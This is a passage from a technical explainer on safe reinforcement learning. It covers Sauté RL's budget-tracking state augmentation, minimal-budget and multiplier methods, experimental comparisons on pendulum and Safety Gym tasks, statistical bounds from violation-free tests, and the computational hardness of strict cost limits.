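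zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ, starting from z₀ = d.

With γ = 1, the update is plain subtraction. The new budget depends only on the current budget z, state and action, so the designer can add z to the state and still have a Markov decision process. The policy then chooses its action based on the pair (s, z).

The last step removes the constraint by changing the reward:

r̃(s, z, a) = r(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and −∞ if z < 0.

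(Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost, so they use +∞ instead.) A policy with any chance of overspending now has an expected reward of −∞, however well it does in other episodes. The result is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A wrapper around the simulator updates z, passes it to the policy and changes the reward, while the training algorithm stays the same.

The budget d is used only as the starting value of z. A policy trained with many starting values can therefore work under different budgets later. The Simmer method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* uses this to start training with a strict budget and relax it gradually.

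Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy that sees only the current state and the remaining budget can do as well as one that remembers the whole episode, at least when each step does either no damage or one unit. They count a failure only when damage occurs with no budget left, so the original limit requires zero failures. Because the number of failures can't be negative, this is the same as requiring the expected number of failures to be zero. That is an ordinary expected-cost constraint, so the policy needs no further memory of the episode.

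Tracking the remaining budget does not by itself make a limit strict. Chow and colleagues' method for CVaR updates its running record by the same rule as Sauté RL, but starts it at the cut-off ν instead of the budget d. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a penalty proportional to how far the total cost exceeds ν. The agent has the same information about its accumulated cost as in Sauté RL, but the penalty for exceeding ν is finite.

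### How a discount makes unspent budget grow

If γ is below 1 and the agent commits no violations, the update divides z by γ at every step, so

zₜ = d/γᵗ.

At γ = 0.99, the unspent budget grows by about 1% per step, which is why late violations pass a discounted limit. For an office agent with d = 0.1, the budget doesn't cover a violation at the start, but it covers one from step 230 if there have been none before. If the agent still has no violations by step 688, the budget is above 100 and its growth covers a violation at every step from then on, so the infinite penalty would never apply.

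Sootla and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by setting the safety discount to 1 in every Sauté run. They also divide z by d, so that it starts at 1, and write that the result is always between zero and one. Without a discount, that is true while the agent stays within budget. With a discount, an unspent budget rises above 1. An overspent budget is negative with or without a discount.

### What the theorems guarantee

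Sootla and colleagues prove three theorems about Sauté RL. Theorem 1 shows that, for a deterministic problem with one constraint, the original constrained problem and the problem with the infinite penalty have the same optimal policies. A Lagrangian problem in which the multiplier can respond to each policy and grow without limit also has the same optimal policies. In ordinary Lagrangian training, the multiplier may instead settle at a finite value.

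Theorem 2 allows random outcomes but replaces the infinite penalty with a finite number n. It needs three conditions:

- The task cost, including the penalty, is bounded, non-negative and lower semicontinuous, which means that it can't suddenly jump upwards at a single point.
- The available actions form a compact set, such as all motor torques between −2 and 2.
- Small changes in the state, budget or action have only small effects on the distribution of the next state and budget.

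The ordinary Bellman equation then holds, so a critic can learn values step by step, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state and remaining budget. As the penalty n grows, the best achievable value converges to its value under an infinite penalty.

The third condition is harder to meet when a robot moves through continuous space and the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, though Sootla and colleagues call all these conditions mild. A tiny movement across the edge then changes z by a whole unit, so the default cost in Safety Gym doesn't strictly satisfy the condition. This problem doesn't arise with finitely many states and actions.

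Theorem 3 states that if the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost, that policy is also optimal under the almost-sure limit. Any chance of an infinite penalty, however small, makes the expected cost infinite, so a policy with a finite expected cost must stay within budget with probability one. The theorem requires at least one such policy to exist. If every policy has some chance of overspending, they all score −∞, and the problem no longer distinguishes a small risk from a large one.

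A computer can't train on an infinite penalty, so the guarantee in Theorem 3 doesn't apply directly to the policies that people use. Theorem 2 relates the optimal values of the finite-penalty and infinite-penalty problems, but those values can converge even if every finite penalty leads to an unsafe policy. Suppose an agent can choose any probability p of incurring one penalised step and gains a reward of √p. With penalty n, it maximises √p − np by choosing p = 1/(4n²). At n = 200, it overspends in one episode out of 160,000. A larger n makes overspending rarer, but no finite n eliminates it. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a large n may fail to approximate the almost-surely safe policy in some settings.

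### The price of a finite penalty

A finite n does not guarantee that every episode stays within the limit, because the best policy may accept some risk in return for more reward. At n = 200, a 0.01% chance of one penalised step lowers the expected reward by 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02. If the risky action adds more than 0.02 to the expected reward, the best policy takes it. An extra reward of 1 would justify a risk of up to about 0.5%.

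The designer then again has to guess how large the penalty must be. To rule out an action that gains 10 and has a one-in-a-million chance of one penalised step, n would have to exceed 10 million. However, Sootla and colleagues used n = 200 for a double pendulum, and when they tried 10,000 and 100,000, they saw additional outliers, which they attribute to numerical problems. Sauté RL still improves on a fixed penalty for every violation, because it applies no penalty until the agent exceeds the budget, and the policy receives the remaining budget as an input.

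The effective penalty also depends on when the agent overspends. Costs are non-negative, so once z is negative it stays negative, and the agent receives the penalty n at every remaining step. If the reward isn't discounted, the total penalty for overspending with a hundred steps left is a hundred times as large as with one step left, although the harm may be the same.

The discount on the task reward also applies to the penalty, even when the safety discount is 1. Sootla and colleagues set the task discount to 0.99 by default. Suppose an action at step 0 makes it certain that the agent will be over budget for the last ten steps of a 1,000-step episode. At n = 200, those ten penalties add up to only about 0.09 after discounting to step 0, so an immediate gain of 0.1 outweighs them. Removing the discount from the safety cost keeps z accurate, but a finite penalty can still be too weak to deter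 an early action that leads to a late violation.

In the formula, the reward at each step depends on the budget at the start of that step, so overspending is penalized only from the next step. This works in Sootla and colleagues' theory, where there is always a next step. In an episode with a fixed end, a program has to check the budget once more after the last action, or overspending on that action goes unpenalized.

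### How much budget an action needs

Checking that the next cost fits within the remaining budget isn't enough, because an action with no immediate cost, such as starting the unstoppable script, can make it certain that the episode will exceed its budget. Sauté RL has to learn from penalties which actions do this, while Castellano and colleagues calculate how much budget each action needs.

They assume finitely many states and actions, damage of 0 or 1 at each step, no discount, and episodes that always end eventually. The minimal budget k*(s, a) is the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of not overspending, provided it acts well afterwards. It satisfies

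k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ],

where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if that transition can do damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers every possible outcome, however unlikely, because the limit has to hold in all of them. The minimum reflects the agent's freedom to choose its next action.

This equation resembles the Bellman equation, but it has many solutions. If we add 1 to every entry in a solution, both sides rise by 1 and the equation still holds. The true minimal budget is the smallest solution, or "smallest fixed point". Castellano and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to this solution if they start from zero everywhere.

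Suppose the script copies three restricted files, one per step, and the agent can also run the search from the earlier example and then finish properly. The updates give:

| Action | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start the script | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait, three files left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait, two files left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
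| Wait, one file left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After one sweep, starting the script appears to need no budget, but its minimal budget rises to 3 as further sweeps account for the later damage. An agent with a remaining budget of 2 may run the search but must not start the script.

Castellano and colleagues prove that, among policies that see only the state and the remaining budget, the feasible ones are exactly those that never choose an action whose minimal budget exceeds what is left. Blocking such actions therefore enforces the limit without any penalty. Because the limit must hold in every episode, the search needs a budget of 1 even if it exposes a record only once in a million runs. An action that could do damage any number of times before the episode ends has an infinite minimal budget, so no finite budget permits it.

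To calculate k*, the agent needs to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. Castellano and colleagues assume a simulator that can start from any state and action. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, then

N ≥ (1/μ) ln(2|S|²|A|/δ)

samples of each state and action are enough to observe them all with probability at least 1 − δ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, δ = 1% and μ = 1%, this is about 2,100 samples for each pair. They call the method sample-efficient because detecting a transition takes less data than estimating its probability accurately. But if the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, the bound rises to about 21 million samples per pair. An agent that has never seen the search expose a record will give it a minimal budget of zero, and its guarantee will be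 wrong.

### Remembering a price instead of a budget

The agent's state can also include a Lagrange multiplier, λ. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy that takes λ as an input and learns the best behaviour for each value of λ. The multiplier keeps adjusting by the usual rule after training ends.

Their example is a robot that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, and must spend at least a third of its time in each. It should spend as much of the remaining time as possible in R₀, which it must pass through to get from R₁ to R₂ but can't stay in for two steps in a row. R₁ and R₂ each have a multiplier, which acts as a bonus for being there. As in the left-right problem, no fixed pair of bonuses singles out a policy that meets both requirements. The best policy spends half its time in R₀ if both bonuses are below 1,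 and stays permanently in the region with the larger bonus if that bonus is above 1.

Updating the bonuses while the robot works solves the problem. If the robot neglects R₁, the bonus for R₁ rises until the robot goes there, then falls until it leaves. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short of a requirement. They prove that the robot's long-run averages meet all the requirements with probability one, and that its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the multiplier's step size and B bounds how far the constraint signal can be from its target at any step. They assume that some policy meets every requirement by a margin, and that each batch of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's averages.

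"With probability one" means something much weaker here than in Sauté RL, because it applies to an average over an endless run and sets no limit on any single task. Policy B would satisfy the office agent's long-run limit if repeated forever.

In the search example, suppose the office agent repeats the task indefinitely, with a permitted average cost of 1 per episode, and updates its multiplier λ after each episode. It always opens the record when λ is below 1, for an average cost of 1.5, and never does when λ is above 1, for an average of 0.5. λ moves back and forth around 1, so over time the agent opens the record in half of its episodes. Because λ depends only on earlier searches, not the current one, the agent still exceeds a budget of 1 in 25% of episodes, just like the memoryless policy.

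Sootla and colleagues object that the multiplier is an unintuitive measure of risk during an episode, and that an agent can track its accumulated cost instead. They are right when the limit applies to each episode. A multiplier suits continuous tasks with a long-run requirement, such as monitoring, where a fixed budget would eventually run out.

Some methods, such as RCRL, make the multiplier depend on the state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty to reduce the oscillation that such multipliers can cause in training. But a state-dependent multiplier doesn't reflect how much of the budget the agent has used unless the state includes the remaining budget. Without it, the screen after the search is the same state whether or not the search exposed a record, so the multiplier is the same too.

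## Do budget-tracking policies stay within budget, and how much can a clean test prove?

Because training uses a finite penalty, only experiments can show whether Sauté RL's policies stay within budget. Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds and tested each policy on 100 episodes, for a total of 500 test episodes per method. Sauté RL ran without a cost discount, while the other methods used varying discounts, with a default of 0.99. This mismatch may explain part of the difference in results.

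### Swinging up a pendulum

In the simplest task, a motor swings a hanging pole upright. A step costs 1 if the pole is 25 degrees to one side of upright, and the cost falls to zero as the pole moves 50 degrees away from that angle. The budget was 30 per episode.

Sootla and colleagues added budget tracking to PPO, its predecessor trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. With budget tracking, all three stayed within budget in every test episode. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the three algorithms each went over budget in some episodes.

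Budget tracking also lowered the reward compared with the Lagrangian versions. The loss was smallest for TRPO, which is partly why Sootla and colleagues used it in their remaining experiments. Two algorithms that plan with a learned model of the environment also stayed within budget and lost some reward, although one was tested on only 25 episodes per policy.

### Safe from some starting positions and unsafe from others

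A double pendulum has a second pole hinged to the end of the first, and the agent has to keep both balanced. The cost depends on the first pole's angle, by the same formula as before. Holding that pole exactly upright incurs a cost of 0.5 per step, or 100 over a full 200-step episode. The budget was 40, so the agent had to give up some reward to meet it.

Lagrangian TRPO and CPO both met the cost limit on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes. They pursued reward from some starting positions and kept the cost low from others. A few episodes looked much like those of unconstrained TRPO.

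The pendulum's physics is deterministic, so chance events in the environment can't explain these differences. The policies resemble the office agent's policy C, which always breaks the rules on payroll queries and never on anything else. Poor tuning is also unlikely to explain the differences, because Sootla and colleagues tried other settings for Lagrangian TRPO and found none that did much better. They describe the Sauté policies as safe almost surely on this task and the best overall.

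### Which parts of the method matter

Sootla and colleagues trained versions of Sauté RL with one part removed. Without the change to the reward, the double-pendulum agent behaved much like unconstrained TRPO, because knowing how much budget is left makes no difference if exceeding it doesn't lower the reward.

Without the remaining budget in the state, the agent earned much less reward and left part of the budget unused, apparently because it was cautious in every episode. On the single pendulum, leaving out the remaining budget did little harm. All the test episodes there started from nearly the same position, so the agent had spent about the same amount by the same point in each. A test with little variety can therefore make tracking the remaining budget seem unnecessary.

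Sootla and colleagues also varied the penalty n on the double pendulum:

| Penalty n | Average reward | Average cost | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Even n = 0 works fairly well, because balancing earns a positive reward and an agent that exceeds the budget loses that reward for the rest of the episode. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers in cost. The table doesn't show these outliers, since up to 5% of episodes can exceed 40 even when the 95th percentile is below it.

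The policies also left very little margin. An episode at the 95th percentile had between 0.3 and 0.6 of its budget left, and a single step at the worst angle costs 1. An optimal policy should use the whole budget if cost and reward conflict, but a small disturbance could then push an episode over the limit.

Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, but a few episodes exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 gave better safety results, probably because the policy had more practice with different amounts of remaining budget.

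### Rare failures in harder tasks

The remaining tasks were Reacher, in which a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region, and two Safety Gym tasks, in which a simple "point" robot or a car has to get around a hazard to a goal. The comparison included a Lagrangian method that limits CVaR over the worst 1% of episodes. It also included PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier using the size and trend of the excess cost as well as its running total. Each entry below gives the average cost, the 90th percentile and the 99th percentile, calculated from episodes collected during training instead of separate tests:

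| Method | Reacher, budget 10 | Point robot, budget 20 | Car, budget about 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 18.2, 19.1, 19.4 | 16.2, 52, 55 | 19.9, 52, 68 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.5, 8.8, 9.1 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0 |
| CPO | 10.0, 11.7, 13.2 | 17.9, 52, 58 | 16.8, 53, 73 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.4, 12.4, 14.9 | 19.2, 52, 55 | 16.7, 51, 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5.7, 10.0, 10.9 | 18.2, 52, 60 | 13.7, 48, 83 |
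| CVaR Lagrangian | 7.8, 13.9, 17.4 | 0.9, 0, 33 | 1.0, 0, 39 |

For the point robot, every average cost is below 20, but under four of the six methods at least a tenth of the episodes had a cost of 52 or more. Sootla and colleagues had set the budget at roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so the average-cost methods had almost nothing to correct and behaved much like an agent with no constraint. This shows how little an average limit can require, but it does not test how well those methods enforce a limit that binds. Tuning also favoured Sauté RL on these two tasks, because Sootla and colleagues tuned its settings but kept the defaults for unconstrained TRPO, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO.

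Sauté RL reduced the cost to zero in about 99% of episodes but didn't eliminate violations. With the car, the average cost was 0.22 even though at most about 1% of episodes had any cost. Those episodes must have averaged at least 22, so at least one exceeded a budget of 20. Sootla and colleagues also report a few outliers over the limit in separate tests. The CVaR method came closest to Sauté RL on the two navigation tasks, but its costliest 1% of episodes had costs of at least 33 with the point robot and 39 with the car. The CVaR method also did badly on Reacher, where none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

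Sauté RL's average reward was slightly lower than Lagrangian TRPO's, at 2.77 compared with 2.96 for the point robot and 2.81 compared with 2.91 for the car. The two methods earned the same reward in most episodes. The difference came from a few episodes in which the Sauté policy seemed to avoid the hazard at the expense of the task.

### Raising the budget during training

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, because the agent learns which actions incur too much cost by exceeding the budget. Sootla and colleagues noticed that a smaller budget usually led to a smaller burst of cost early in training, so they designed Simmer, which starts with a strict budget and gradually relaxes it.

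Sootla and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting the budget schedule. One uses a proportional-integral controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current error and the sum of past errors. The other learns by trial and error when to raise, hold or lower the budget. On the single pendulum, both had fewer episodes over budget during training than Sauté RL with PPO. The controller did better of the two, but it relied on a schedule the designers had written in advance. Neither method removed the initial burst of violations, which the researchers consider unavoidable for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment.

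Simmer was also tested with average-cost limits in six Safety Gym tasks, where the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Its average cost per step over all of training was 22% to 30% lower than PID Lagrangian's. With the point robot in a goal task, for example, Simmer averaged 17.7 per thousand steps and PID Lagrangian averaged 25.1. But the average of 10, 15, 20 and 25 is 17.5, so the stricter early budgets can account for nearly all of that difference. By the end of training, both methods had an average cost of about 25 in most tasks. Simmer earned more reward in two tasks and less in four. With the car in its goal task, for instance, it earned 24.0 compared with PID Lagrangian's 27.5. Simmer also needs more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

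### What other researchers found

*OmniSafe* (2023) presents a software library that reimplements many safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and reports tests of Sauté RL and Simmer on 14 tasks with a cost limit of 25. Both methods kept their average cost below 25 in six tasks where a simulated robot runs or swims under a speed limit. Sauté RL with PPO earned about as much reward as Lagrangian TRPO with a four-legged robot (2,979 and 3,042), but less than half as much with a swimming robot (36 and 81).

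Sauté RL performed poorly in all eight navigation tasks, with average rewards between −3.1 and 2.0. In the car's easier goal task, Sauté TRPO averaged a reward of 1.9 at a cost of 4.9, while Lagrangian TRPO averaged 27.0 at a cost of 26.8, slightly over the limit of 25. Sauté RL wasn't reliably safe either. In the harder of two tasks where a car must press buttons, its average cost was 47 with PPO and 75 with TRPO, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit.

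These results probably differ from the original ones partly because of where the hazards were placed. Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazard's position so that every test problem would be solvable, whereas Safety Gym tasks usually place hazards at random. Tuning probably also contributed, since *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that extensive tuning improved several of OmniSafe's methods, including on the button tasks.

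The penalty may be another reason. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that Sauté RL's penalty is the same whether the agent is slightly or far over budget, so the agent learns little from violations about how to improve. Like a joint chance constraint, this penalty also gives an agent already over budget no reason to avoid further harm.

UCP, the method in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, also tells the agent how much of its budget remains, but it limits the expected excess, E[max(C − b, 0)], where b is the budget, so larger overspends count for more. If the expected excess is exactly zero, episodes stay within budget with probability one. In practice, UCP allows a small tolerance. It earned at least as much reward as the baselines, including Sauté RL, in all six speed-limit tasks, and much more in all 16 navigation tasks.

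Five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, on the car's easier goal task with a budget of 25, show how often several variants went over:

| What the method limits | Remaining budget in the state | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Average cost | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Expected excess | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
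| Expected excess, trained for many budgets | Yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

Adding the remaining budget to the state did not reduce violations when the limit applied to the average. Changing the limit reduced them but also lowered the reward by 18%. The last variant, the full UCP method, went over budget in about one episode in 11. Those episodes had an average cost of 31.4, which is 6.4 over budget, so the expected excess was only about 0.6 per episode (0.094 × 6.4). The expected excess can therefore be small even when many episodes go slightly over budget.

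### What 500 clean episodes prove

*Sauté RL* describes its pendulum policies as safe "with probability 1". *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) more cautiously describes the method as a way to "target" almost-sure safety. The evidence for the pendulum policies is 500 test episodes without a violation, but a policy that sometimes overspends could produce the same result.

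Suppose each episode independently goes over budget with probability p. The probability that n episodes in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 500 episodes without a violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.6%. Over 10,000 episodes of use, that rate would mean about 60 violations. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean episodes, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. No finite number of clean episodes lowers the bound to zero, so testing alone can't establish that a policy meets an almost-sure limit.

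Short tests are much better at detecting frequent small failures than rare large ones. Policy B, which opens a hundred restricted files in 0.1% of episodes, has a 61% chance of passing a test of 500 episodes, and catching it with 95% probability takes about 3,000 episodes. Policy A, which commits one violation in 10% of episodes, would almost certainly fail within the first hundred.

The 500 pendulum episodes also came from five different policies, so the 0.6% bound applies to the average of their violation rates. Each policy had only 100 episodes, which bounds its rate at about 3%. A policy with a 0.7% violation rate, like the safest UCP variant, would complete 100 episodes without a violation about half the time.

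Retraining the agent produces a sixth policy, for which the existing evidence is even weaker. Even if all five training runs had produced perfectly safe policies, the same calculation with n = 5 would allow up to 45% of future runs to produce unsafe ones. A developer should therefore test the exact policy that people will use.

The calculation also assumes that the developer chose the policy before the test. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions for 500 episodes each, all with a violation rate of 0.5%, and keeps one that passes with no violations. Each version has an 8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 82%. To get a valid bound, the developer has to test the chosen version again on new episodes.

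### The violation rate and the confidence in it

A statement such as "at most 0.6%, with 95% confidence" contains two separate numbers. The 0.6% is a bound on how often the agent goes over budget. The 95% describes the reliability of the test: if the true rate were above 0.6%, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It does not mean that 95% of episodes are safe. Nor does it mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.6%, unless we also assume how likely each rate was before the test. (If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the probability does come out at about 95%.)

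Extra episodes can improve either number, but not equally cheaply:

| Confidence | Bound after 500 clean episodes | Clean episodes needed for a bound of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 0.9% | 46,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.4% | 69,000 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many clean episodes, while cutting the bound on the violation rate to a tenth takes ten times as many. A developer can therefore be very confident of a bound that is far too loose. For example, 500 clean episodes show with 99.9% confidence only that the violation rate is at most one episode in 73.

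For a chance constraint, the test compares the bound with the permitted probability δ. If δ is 1%, about 300 clean episodes are enough to show at 95% confidence that the agent meets the constraint. A single violation raises the bound but doesn't prove that the agent fails the constraint. One violation in 500 episodes gives an upper bound of about 0.95%, still just below 1%.

### When the tasks change after testing

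A violation rate, like an average cost, depends on the mix of tasks, which may differ between testing and use. Policy C would pass a test of any length that had no payroll queries. The single-pendulum test has a similar gap because all its episodes started with the pole hanging down.

If the mix changes only moderately, the test still gives a bound. Suppose no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the test, and the violation rate within each situation stays the same. Then the overall rate in use is at most k times the test rate, so the bound becomes 3k/n. With k = 10, 500 clean episodes guarantee only that the rate is at most 6%. If a situation arises in use but never occurred in the test, no finite k exists, so there is no bound.

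The violation rate within a situation can also change. After a software update, for instance, a search that used to be harmless may start to expose restricted records. The original statement about the test remains correct, but its 95% confidence does not apply to the updated system, because none of the test episodes came from that system.

Correlated episodes cause a related problem within the test. If the office agent works through 500 tasks in the same set of folders, and none of those folders contains a restricted file, the test provides little evidence about how the agent behaves in folders that do. The 500 tasks are then closer to one observation than to 500 independent ones.

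A developer who knows which situations matter can test each one separately. With ten types of task and 500 clean episodes for each, the bound for any single type is 0.6% at 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once, the developer can allow each a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises each bound to about 1.1%. This takes 5,000 episodes in total, but the 1.1% bound then holds for any mix of the ten types, as long as the episodes within each type remain similar to those tested.

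## Can a strict constraint be met, and what does it cost?

No finite test can show that an agent meets a limit with probability one, and in some environments no agent can meet it. Suppose the office agent must run at least one search in every task, and each search has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a restricted record. Every policy then violates an almost-sure limit with a budget of zero.

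### When every action carries some risk

Random noise alone can make a strict constraint impossible to meet. Curi and colleagues give the example of a system whose state at each step is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. If the safe region extends five standard deviations either side of the centre, the system leaves it in about one of every 1,700 runs of 1,000 steps. Shorter runs reduce this risk but never eliminate it.

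One reply is to allow a small probability of violation, δ. The agent that has to search can meet a joint chance constraint with δ = 0.1%, but one search per task uses only a thousandth of that allowance, and the agent can use the rest to open restricted files on purpose. A designer who wants to allow only accidental violations needs two separate costs, one for accidental exposures, with a chance constraint, and one for files the agent chooses to open, with a strict limit.

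Another reply is to make sure the agent always has a harmless action available, such as waiting or handing the task to a person. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies constraints that require the running total of cost to stay within the budget at every step with probability one. It proves that if every state offers a zero-cost action, the agent only needs to look one step ahead to avoid getting trapped. It can take any action whose largest possible cost fits the remaining budget, because it can always take zero-cost actions afterwards. The unstoppable script doesn't meet this condition, since even waiting has a cost once the script is running.

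The MASE algorithm assumes such a fallback, an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can be expensive if a person has to help, for example when a robot is in a hazardous place. The agent would then need to learn its own way back, which they leave to future work. Stops also interrupt exploration, which they suggest is why MASE finished training in Safety Gym with less reward than the less safe methods.

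### Why training alone doesn't rule out an action

Even when a perfectly safe policy exists, the usual kinds of policy network can't represent it. For a choice between separate actions, the network gives each action a score, f, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(f(s, a)) / Σ exp(f(s, b)), summed over all actions b.

An exponential is always positive, so every action keeps some probability as long as its score is finite. Suppose that at every step the office agent has ten actions, one of them forbidden, and that the other nine have equal scores. The risk depends on how far the forbidden action's score lies below theirs:

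| Gap in score | Risk per step | Risk over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.075% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 0.0000034% | 0.0034% |

Widening the gap also gets harder as training goes on. The gradient that lowers the forbidden action's score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the action's current probability, so it is about 150 times weaker at a gap of 10 than at a gap of 5. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed penalty, p falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so halving the risk takes about as much further training as the agent has already had. Single-precision arithmetic rounds p to zero only when the gap reaches about 100.

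Robots usually draw their motor commands from a Gaussian distribution, which has the same problem because it gives every range of commands a positive probability. If commands above 0.5 are forbidden and the policy draws from a Gaussian with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, the risk of a forbidden command is 0.13% per step and 74% over 1,000 steps. Always using the mean after training removes this risk, though the mean itself may be above 0.5 in some states.

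The solution is to use code outside the network to remove the forbidden actions. A mask sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest before the agent chooses. With a Gaussian policy, the program can redraw any command above 0.5. In the example, that happens about once in 740 draws, so the strict limit hardly changes the robot's behaviour. A safety filter can also block forbidden actions. All these methods require knowing which actions to block, including ones that look harmless, like starting the script.

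A strict limit on the running total has the advantage that it never requires a policy that acts at random, as McMahan and Zhu prove, whereas an average limit can, as in the left-right problem. Given any random policy that respects the strict limit, we can keep only the most rewarding of the actions it might take at each choice. The resulting deterministic policy earns at least as much and still respects the limit.

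### How hard it is to find the best policy

A strict limit can make the best policy much harder to compute. Suppose the office agent may disclose at most 10 customer records per episode and can send any of three reports, which share no records. The first contains 6 records and earns 60, while the other two each contain 5 records and earn 45.

| Limit | Best policy | Average reward | Records disclosed |
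|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on average | First report always, second in 80% of episodes | 96 | 11 in 80% of episodes, 6 in the rest |
| 10 in every episode | Second and third reports | 90 | 10 |
| 9 in every episode | First report only | 60 | 6 |

Under the average limit, the agent can start with the report that earns most per record and use up the remaining budget by sending another report some of the time. Under the strict limit, it must send each report whole or not at all, so it has to find the combination that earns the most within the budget. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness.

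A second strict limit can make it hard to find any acceptable policy. Suppose the agent must send each of many reports to one of two colleagues, and neither may receive more than half of the records the reports contain. An acceptable policy exists only if the reports can be split into two groups with equal numbers of records, and checking this is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove that with two or more limits, it is NP-hard to find even a policy that respects them and comes within some fixed distance of the best reward. In the example, an acceptable policy is easy to find if the agent may decline to send reports, since sending nothing respects both limits.

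Many problems with a single limit are still easy. The difficulty depends on how many different running totals the agent can reach. If each disclosure costs 1 and the budget is 50, there are only 51 possible totals, so tracking them makes the problem at most 51 times as large. With three separate budgets of 50, there can be more than 130,000 combinations of totals. Finely measured costs make the problem harder still, because every combination of actions may produce a different total. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on randomly generated knapsack problems with just 15 steps.

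Their approximation rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, which merges nearly equal totals. H is the number of steps, and ε is the amount by which the designer will let the total cost exceed the budget. The resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget, but it can exceed the budget by up to ε. With ε set to 10% of the budget, the method solved 100-step problems in about two seconds.

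To avoid overspending, the designer can run the same method with the budget reduced by ε. The loss of reward can be large, because a slightly smaller budget may exclude the best combination. In the example with three reports, reducing the budget from 10 to 9 lowers the best reward from 90 to 60. In McMahan and Zhu's random problems, however, the method earned similar rewards with and without the reduction, so large losses may be unusual.

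*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) avoids exceeding the budget by rounding rewards instead of costs. The agent tracks how much reward it still has to earn, and the algorithm looks for the lowest-cost way to earn it. The policy stays within a single strict budget, and its reward is within ε of the best. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the bound contains H⁷S⁵, which is 10³⁶ for H = 1,000 steps and S = 1,000 states.

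McMahan reports that finding even one deterministic policy that meets a chance constraint is NP-hard. Allowing a small probability δ of violation can therefore make a strict limit achievable in principle while making the computation harder.

These algorithms mostly can't be used on large problems because they work through a list of all the states, and nobody can list every combination of documents and messages that the office agent might see. In practice, a designer trains a network instead, with no guarantee that its policy is the best one. This sacrifices reward but not necessarily safety. An agent that always has a zero-cost action and a reliable check on costs can stay within the limit even if its policy is far from the best.

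### What happens to the multiplier at a zero budget

Lagrangian methods have a further difficulty with strict limits. Their guarantees usually assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the limit with room to spare:

E[C] ≤ d − ζ for some ζ > 0.

The number ζ is called the slack. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the condition mild because designers usually know of a policy that is safer than required. But when d = 0 and costs are non-negative, the condition always fails, since no policy can have an average cost below zero. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for MDPs with Peak Constraints* (2020) assumes the same condition for limits at each step.

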